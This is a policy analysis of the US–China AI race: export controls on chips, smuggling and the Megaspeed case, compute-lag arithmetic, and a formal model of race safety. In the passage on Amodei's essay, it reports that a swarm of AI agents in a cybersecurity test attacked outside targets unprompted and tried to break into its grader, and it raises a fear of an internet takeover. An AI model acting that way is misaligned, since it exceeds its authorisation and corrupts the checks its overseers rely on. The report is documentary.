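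In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. If the report is right, Chinese expertise made surveillance more effective, but the governments had already chosen their targets. Overall, the evidence supports the view that Chinese systems help rulers who already want to repress, but gives little support to the idea that these systems turn free countries into dictatorships.

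### Replacing "the Party" with "any single state"

One way to test the premise is to put "any single state" wherever it mentions the Party, and see which reasons for fear remain.

| Reason for fear | If another state held the AI |
|---|---|
| AI lets rulers manage with fewer watchers and enforcers | Applies to every government |
| Courts, the press and voters cannot stop the ruler | Applies to other autocracies, and to a democracy whose checks have failed |
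| The ruler has used AI to help detain a minority in huge numbers | Applies to the Party because of Xinjiang |
| Surveillance exports help other autocrats | Applies less to the United States, which has sold them fewer systems |
| Foreigners have no vote on how the holder treats them | Applies to every state |

Much of the case against the Party therefore applies to any unaccountable government. Anthropic says it focuses on the Party because China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. A Russian or Saudi lead would raise similar fears, but neither country is close to one.

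#### The case for accountable control

The best reason to prefer a democracy is that it can discover and correct its own abuses. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI spied on and harassed civil rights leaders and other activists. A Senate committee exposed the details in the mid-1970s, and Congress set up permanent oversight of the intelligence agencies. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress ended that programme in 2015. Nobody in China could hold an inquiry like the Senate's into Xinjiang, and the Party still censors discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen killings.

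Elections also limit how long one leader holds power, and companies can refuse government demands, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Ryan and colleagues accept that predictive policing and automated welfare decisions have harmed people in democracies, but argue that such harm usually comes from neglect or weak oversight, while the Chinese system is intended for political control.

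The distinction is sometimes too generous to democracies. In 1942 the United States deliberately interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, and the Census Bureau helped the army find where they lived. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld their removal from their homes. Accountability did eventually work, but Congress did not apologise until 1988, 46 years after the internment began.

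#### The case against any single holder

That delay matters if AI brings power quickly. The FBI programme ran for 15 years and the collection of phone records for about 14. A government that gained lasting control within two or three years of getting powerful AI might never face an inquiry. Elections help only while the losers have to leave office, and they leave partly because soldiers, police and civil servants would refuse to keep them there. In April 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought warned that leaders could use AI systems loyal to them to seize power even in established democracies. The ability to rule without human helpers would therefore weaken one of the main reasons for trusting a democracy with powerful AI.

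*‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, a commentary in ASPI's *The Strategist*, presents China as a warning to democracies and calls for them to regulate their own governments' use of AI. A democratic government that rejected such limits would, like the Party, be asking its citizens to rely on its good character.

Elections have also done little to restrain American power abroad. Voters did not stop their government from helping to overthrow elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and most Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003. China has fought fewer wars abroad than the United States in recent decades, but it pursues its critics across borders. Freedom House, an American organisation that has long relied on US government money, recorded 1,219 physical attacks, abductions, deportations and similar acts by governments against exiles between 2014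 and 2024. It attributed 22 per cent of them to China, the largest share of any country.

The claim that Party control would be worse is strongest for people in China, for exiles, and for people in Taiwan, who could come under Party rule. It is weaker for someone in Brazil or Kenya, who might reasonably prefer an American lead to a Chinese one but still want neither country to be able to dominate.

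### The view from third countries

In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models, with no exception for allies. Customers of an American AI service depend on a connection that the US government can close. Someone who has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it whatever the Chinese government does. But the model may have political limits, and the user might not get the next version if China tightens its export rules. Because these risks differ, a careful government might use both American and Chinese suppliers.

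Europeans had worried about American suppliers before June. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

Southeast Asian governments have dealt with both China and the United States. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system using Huawei chips and a DeepSeek model, but the government quickly distanced itself from the plan as American officials raised concerns. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a state-backed programme, released a version of its regional language model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions were based on American models. Qwen was free to adapt and handled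 Asian languages well, so Singapore could choose it without siding with China politically.

Polls show more distrust of China than of the United States on AI, but no great confidence in either. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 27 per cent trusted China and 53 per cent trusted the European Union. When Pew asked people that year which country posed the greatest threat to their own, 68 per cent of Mexicans and 59 per cent of Canadians named the United States, while 53 per cent of Japanese and 52 per cent of Australians named China.

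Preferences can also change quickly. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics and businesspeople across Southeast Asia which power their region should choose if it had to align with one. In 2024, 50.5 per cent chose China, and in 2025, 52.3 per cent chose the United States. None of these surveys included a question about who should control the most capable AI, and all were conducted before the June 2026 order.

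## Export controls on chips and computing power

The argument's sixth premise is that denying China compute keeps it behind without doing too much harm. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement could double the American lead in compute in 2027, from 6 times China's total to 12 times. A simple calculation suggests this would set Chinese developers back by about six months, perhaps only three.

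### Why governments control chips

AI developers need researchers, methods, data and compute. Researchers can change employers, and methods and data spread over the internet, but chips have to physically cross borders. Very few companies can make the best chips. The industry depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A few governments acting together can therefore cut off most of the supply.

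*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are about AI and only incidentally about semiconductors. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and experts expect the largest systems could need millions by 2030. Having weaker chips becomes a greater disadvantage as clusters grow. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which would use more electricity and make the work harder to divide among the chips.

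Developers also need chips to run the finished model. If Chinese and American models were equally good, a country with ten times the compute could still run about ten times as many copies, which RAND compares to having ten times as many AI workers.

Officials can count chips as they leave the factory but lose track of them once a buyer resells them or rents them out. Most changes to the controls since 2022 have addressed either this problem or new Nvidia chips that stayed just within the limits.

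### The rules from 2022 to early 2025

The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip above two thresholds, one for processing power and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. It also covered the equipment for making advanced chips and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories produce them. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both thresholds. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which had the same processing power for AI but which it could sell to China legally because their connections were slower.

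A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, closed that gap. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for connection speed, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. To make resale harder, it also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but plenty of fast memory, making it poor for training models but good for running them.

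In December 2024 the US Commerce Department tightened controls on what China needs to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, including some that foreign companies make with American technology. The department also added about 140 companies to its Entity List of buyers who need a licence for American goods.

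The Biden administration's last step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easy terms for close allies, limits for most other countries and near-total denial for China. It also added the control on model weights mentioned earlier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, reports that industry and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took another 18 months to formally repeal it. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which earlier guidance still applied.

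### Selling the H200 to China

The Trump administration changed course several times on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip there, in July it said it would grant such licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the government received 25 per cent. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculated that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, and noted that Huawei did not plan to match it before the last quarter of 2027.

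The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials, who had previously presumed they would refuse licences for such chips, would now judge each case. The revision capped shipments of a given chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. Sellers had to show that the orders would take no factory capacity from American customers, and buyers had to screen their users to prevent unauthorised remote access. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, interprets the change as a move from strict exclusion to managed access.

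The cap was generous. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that sales at the full cap would raise China's total processing power to more than three and a half times its expected level for 2026. That increase alone would shrink a sixfold American lead to less than twofold. The institute also doubts that anyone could keep the chips away from military users.

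Nvidia seems to have sold far fewer H200s than officials had approved. Its licensed sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $2.4 billion, which would be about 80,000 chips if each costs about $30,000. That is less than a tenth of the approved number.

### Megaspeed

American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, of passing chips to China. According to a joint statement issued on 16 November (Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

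The case became a scandal in November 2026, when news outlets reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of being a Chinese spy. China called the spying accusation groundless, and Megaspeed said its business was lawful and that Alice Huang had left in August 2025, according to *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Jensen Huang resigned, but Nvidia reinstated him within two weeks.

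Why the government took so long to act is still disputed. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the export control bureau, and that the department delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to prosecutors, who may have wanted to protect a criminal case. The joint statement confirms that prosecutors took over but does not mention a pause. Democrats in Congress have opened their own inquiry into Nvidia's influence.

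On 23 November, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred. In Singapore, police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations in Singapore are also continuing.

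The affair shows how slow enforcement can be, though it does not prove that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Commerce took about two years to blacklist a company it already suspected, and the listing was its first since October 2025. Reuters reported in June that the administration had held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid tension with Beijing.

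### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of compute. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking who will use the data centre. The rule also covers companies in other countries under American arms embargoes, and foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Officials decide on licences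 case by case.

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million points of total processing performance. A chip's points are how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the full speed assumed earlier for a cluster of ten thousand chips, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, which both governments have used to mark a very large model.

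Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to ByteDance. This exceeds the limit, so the data centre must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or rent out fewer chips. It cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two buildings that share work over a network, because the rule counts linked data centres together. If ByteDance used the chips only to recommend videos on TikTok, the arrangement would be exempt. This exemption may be hard to police, since the same chips can train a language model.

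The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller reports the shipment. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore obtain chips more easily than a Malaysian one, which gives American cloud companies a commercial reason to like the rule. The United States has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

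The market reacted quickly to the rule. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks suspended loans for related projects, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The three writers work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry. The firm counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

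Chinese companies can still use computing power outside China. SemiAnalysis expects them to train models at home and run them abroad. This makes sense because a company can serve users from many small, unconnected sites but cannot easily train a large model that way. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from outside the country.

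### How many chips reach China anyway

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips, and estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* (2025) put the number in the tens of thousands. CNAS estimated the same year that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's later figure, the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, is higher partly because it covers several years and counts each newer chip as more than one H100.

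SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would equal about a million H100s. The firm compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number in data centres outside China, and infers that much of the difference went to China. Any data centre outside China that it has overlooked would make the estimate too high.

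Nanos and colleagues use trade statistics as public evidence. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China, but the two governments count differently. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears only in the Chinese figure, even if it is an ordinary office server not subject to export controls.

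The prices are better evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would be 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if every server held eight. Legal H200 sales are unlikely to explain these shipments, because licensed chips have to pass through the United States for testing. The statistics still do not identify whose chips were inside, and outsiders cannot check the private data behind SemiAnalysis's larger estimate.

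Criminal cases confirm that large chip-smuggling schemes exist. The Departments of Commerce and Justice report charges against 17 people in six investigations, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. These cases set at best a lower limit on the amount of smuggling, because prosecutors can count only the schemes they find.

### What the shortage does to Chinese developers

Chinese executives have said for years that they lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Tencent spent less than planned in 2025 and blamed the supply of AI chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of the company's compute, while OpenAI and others could put huge amounts of compute into research. Lin saw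 at most a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders in the next three to five years. Executives have some reason to exaggerate, because a shortage excuses weak results and helps them ask for state support, but these complaints risk alarming investors.

The controls have also raised costs. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay 60 per cent more for compute than they would without controls. At that price, a given budget buys about five eighths as much. Domestic chips have helped less than their numbers suggest. Epoch AI found that many were defective and that the supply was spread across many developers, which makes it hard to assemble one large cluster.

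Critics of export controls usually cite DeepSeek's V3, the model on which the company later built R1. DeepSeek reported training V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3 is good evidence that a skilled team can do a lot with a small cluster, but it is weak evidence about the later controls, because DeepSeek used chips that those controls would have blocked.

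The shortage also gave Chinese developers a reason to save compute. Chan describes several of their methods in his testimony to Congress. Many Chinese models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and Zhipu and other Chinese laboratories adopted its method. Moonshot found another way to process texts of up to a million tokens with much less memory. These methods don't necessarily reduce the American lead, because the Chinese developers publish them and American companies can copy them.

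### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group, which sells research on China to businesses, compares two policies the United States could follow until 2030. Under the transactional policy, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the largest American cloud companies. Under the strict one, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. For each policy, Rhodium divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

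| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12. By 2030, however, the growth of Chinese chipmaking matters more than any U.S. action on smuggling or rental. It reduces the lead under strict enforcement from 17 times to 5. Both scenarios assume that the United States closes existing loopholes, because a deal over rented chips gives Washington little influence if Chinese companies can get the same chips elsewhere.

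Trump's worries about Chinese retaliation and the disagreements among his advisers may lead to the middle course that Rhodium expects. The United States would then face some of the drawbacks of both policies while China continued to build its own industry.

### Turning a lead in compute into months

A ratio of 12 is hard to compare with the four to eight months by which Chinese models trail. To convert one into the other, suppose that the compute used to train the best models grows by the same factor, g, every year. A country with one Rth of the leader's compute then has what the leader had L years earlier, where g^L = R. Solving for L gives

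L = ln(R)/ln(g)

If the follower's computing power grows by a factor of g = 4 each year, a sixfold lead amounts to ln(6)/ln(4) = 1.29 years, or about 15.5 months, and a twelvefold lead to about 21.5 months. Doubling the lead adds six months whatever its starting size, because the follower's own computing power doubles in that time.

The growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI put it at four to five times a year for leading models up to early 2024, but developers have since published little about how much compute they use. The doubling would equal 5.2 months of growth at a fivefold annual rate, or 7.6 months at a threefold rate.

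This calculation also leaves out better methods. Epoch AI has estimated that they reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. If both countries learn them at the same time, the follower can reach the leader's level of a year ago with a third of the compute the leader used, and the formula becomes L = ln(R)/ln(3g). The table shows the lag in months.

| US lead in compute | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute grows fivefold a year | Fourfold growth and shared better methods |
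|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9.5 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| 6 times | 15.5 | 13.4 | 8.7 |
| 12 times | 21.5 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 17 times | 24.5 | 21.1 | 13.7 |

With a sixfold lead, the last column gives a lag of 8.7 months, close to the eight months that CAISI measured for DeepSeek's model. Doubling the lead to twelvefold adds only 3.3 months. The match with CAISI's figure may be partly luck, because distillation also shortens the real lag and American developers lengthen it by keeping many of their best methods secret.

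A country also puts only some of its chips into any one training run. If Chinese developers devoted twice as large a share of their chips to training, a sixfold lead in total chips would become a threefold lead in training, and the first column would give 9.5 months instead of 15.5. They would then have fewer chips left to serve customers, so the controls would still limit them.

The formula also applies to individual loopholes. If rented chips make up a quarter of China's compute, as the Institute for Progress estimates, and the new rule removed all of them, a sixfold lead would become eightfold. That would add about two and a half months in the first column and just under one and a half in the last.

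A twelvefold lead in computing power also lets American companies run far more AI agents at once, an advantage that the lag of a few months does not measure. If AI is doing most AI research by then, the extra agents could matter more than the lag.

### Objections to the controls

#### China will build its own chips sooner

*Export Controls Backfire*, published by the American security news site The Cipher Brief, argues that the controls gained time but pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology and rely less on large numbers of chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a similar case, and his company would earn billions from looser rules.

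The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan. Still, many Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips while they could buy them, so the controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win.

Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so it gains little when a competitor leaves the market unless it can make more. The main obstacle is chipmaking equipment, which the United States and its allies also restrict. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's total computing power. David Feith, a former Trump White House official now at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight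 times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

If this reply is wrong, strict enforcement could make Chinese chipmaking grow quickly, while a deal over rented chips would keep its growth slow. In that case, Rhodium's figures give the United States a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give a larger lead in 2027, 12 times instead of 7, so its value would depend on what the United States did between 2027 and 2030.

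#### Sales keep China dependent

Nvidia also argues that Chinese developers who use its chips will keep writing software for them, and that this gives Washington influence over China. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found the remark insulting and discouraged companies from buying the H20 partly because of it. If Beijing sees dependence on American chips as a trap, it will try to end that dependence however good the chips are.

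The influence gained from selling chips is also weaker than it sounds. The United States can refuse to sell a company more chips, but it cannot take back the ones the company already owns, which will work for years. By contrast, a cloud company that rents out chips can cut off a customer within minutes and can see roughly how much compute the customer uses. The dependence argument therefore supports Rhodium's transactional scenario better than it supports Nvidia's wish to sell chips directly. The largest American cloud companies would profit from that scenario, just as Anthropic would profit from stricter rules that held back its Chinese competitors.

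#### The benefit depends on AI developing quickly

Brookings and Jeffrey Ding, who, as noted earlier, doubt that the window is short, do not sell chips, although Brookings has accepted donations from large technology companies. If the most powerful AI is decades away, a delay of a few months will make little difference, and China will have time to build the industry the controls were meant to prevent. American companies will also have given up years of revenue that could have paid for research.

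Even then, Ding's emphasis on spreading technology widely implies that the controls have some value, because a country short of chips can't run AI in every office and factory. But that value lasts only until China makes enough chips, which is more likely within 20 years than within three. The case for strict controls is therefore strongest for people who expect very powerful AI before about 2030.

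#### China can retaliate

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. The day after the December 2024 rule, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three other materials with military and electronic uses. In October 2025, soon after Washington extended its blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it, China announced broad controls on rare earths. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

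Supporters of the controls reply that retaliation also hurts China, because its customers open mines and refineries elsewhere. But new refineries take years to build, and a shortage of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks. The threat of retaliation has already led Washington to keep more than 100 companies off the blacklist. The twelvefold lead in Rhodium's strict scenario depends on the United States accepting this risk every year through 2027 and beyond, which it has not done so far.

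## Whether racing to stay ahead makes AI safer or more dangerous

The argument's seventh premise is that a country well ahead in AI has time to be careful. Critics answer that trying to get and stay ahead makes every developer hurry. Both claims can be true. In a simple model of the race, a larger lead makes the leader safer, but more hostility makes it less safe. The present American lead of about four to eight months is shorter than the extra year or two that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to have.

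### Races, arms races and the security dilemma

The first developer to reach some level of AI wins the race only if it gains a lasting advantage. *Contain and verify*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the race can't be won this way, because the United States could build powerful AI first and still be in danger when China built it later.

An arms race is a military build-up, with no necessary end point, in which each state answers the other's new weapons with more of its own. Parts of the AI contest, such as drones and cyber weapons, fit this description, but most of the money comes from companies that want customers.

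A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive AI is hard to tell from offensive AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help repair them or break in, and a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its owner intends.

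This last idea best fits relations between Washington and Beijing because it does not require either government to want domination. American officials see chip controls as protection, while Chinese officials see them as an attempt to keep China weak and have responded with controls on rare earths. In *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said each side wants to stop the other from gaining a chokepoint over its technology.

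### A lead as a safety margin

In 2017, Amodei warned that "Technology races can raise the risk of safety catastrophes," according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*. The claim that a lead can reduce that risk became prominent in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead, for example by putting extra work into alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend).

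In early 2025 Amodei defended the democracies' lead in AI mainly as a matter of power. After DeepSeek released R1, he wrote in an essay that the company's models made export controls "even more existentially important". The essay was mainly about whether the United States alone, or China as well, would have the strongest AI. Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI summit that February listed the democracies' lead and the risks of AI as separate topics. By January 2026 Amodei had connected the two, arguing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

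On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for using that buffer to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, during a cybersecurity test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to, including Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

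Amodei's essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and a speed limit, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. Amodei expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

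Amodei's follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns the plan into principles for legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. He still rejects a general pause and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He therefore asks for both slower progress at home and tighter controls on China. If China does not slow down too, every month that American developers spend on caution shortens their lead, and the controls are meant to make up for that loss.

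#### How much caution the lead can buy

If Chinese models are eight months, or about 240 days, behind and keep up their pace, two waits of 90 days would leave the United States 60 days ahead, and a third would put it behind. An extra year would use up more than the whole lead. The earlier calculation suggested that doubling the American advantage in compute would add three to six months, giving a lead of 11 to 14 months. That might be enough for one extra year but not for two.

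Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks even two years would be far too few. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, so he thinks the United States cannot rely on its lead and will probably need China's agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that Washington is serious, then try very hard for a deal. He would resume research only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

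The headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the opposite complaint. But a slowdown might shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay. *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, given that no other country can produce a frontier model. Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation. Slower American progress would slow them too if copying explains much of their progress, but not if they have mostly relied on their own methods.

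#### Whether the leader would spend it

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, which shows that a leading company will sometimes give up sales to be cautious. But American progress accelerated in 2026 while the United States was already ahead. Castillo and Chan report that when Amodei called for slower development, President Trump replied that the country was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

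A government that wants to continue a race can usually find a reason to, even after the original reason is gone. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the following month, but the project did not slow down. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue.

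Anthropic's commercial interests also give reason to doubt its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown could protect a company that is ahead, but it would also reduce that company's revenue.

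### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

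A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that can see each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then expect to get s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The follower therefore holds back as long as

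(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The greatest safety the leader can choose without tempting the follower to overtake is Δ/e, capped at 1. At this equilibrium, neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster, in per cent.

| Leader's advantage, Δ | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
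| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The table supports Amodei in that a large lead is much safer than a small one at any level of enmity. It also supports the critics, because halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. A policy that doubled the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1 would leave the chance of disaster at 80 per cent. Only the follower's enmity matters here, so Beijing's beliefs about life under an American victory affect how careful American developers can be. A credible promise of restraint could therefore reduce the risk as much as withholding a shipment of chips.

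An advantage of 1 means that the leader could take every precaution and still draw level with a rival that took none, so the lead can be expressed in months. If full precautions add two years, an eight-month lead is an advantage of 0.33, and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent at full enmity and 33 per cent at half. A 14-month lead would cut these figures to 42 per cent and zero. If full precautions take ten years, which is closer to Lifland's view, an eight-month lead hardly reduces the risk, which is 93 per cent at full enmity and 87 per cent at half. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or knows how long alignment will take.

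Knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Suppose each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety of 1/2. If they know both capabilities, the leader's average safety is 1/3, the same as its average lead. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because teams cut their precautions most when they can see that a rival is close. Public rankings and espionage could therefore add to the pressure to cut precautions. By contrast, evaluators who check how carefully a rival works could reassure each side that the other is not cutting corners.

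More teams also increase the danger. With n teams and no information, each team chooses a safety of 1/n, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. This strengthens the case for keeping chips from additional developers. It also shows why a lead over China cannot by itself make American developers careful. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI compete with one another, often releasing rival models only weeks apart, and Amodei's second step is meant to address that competition.

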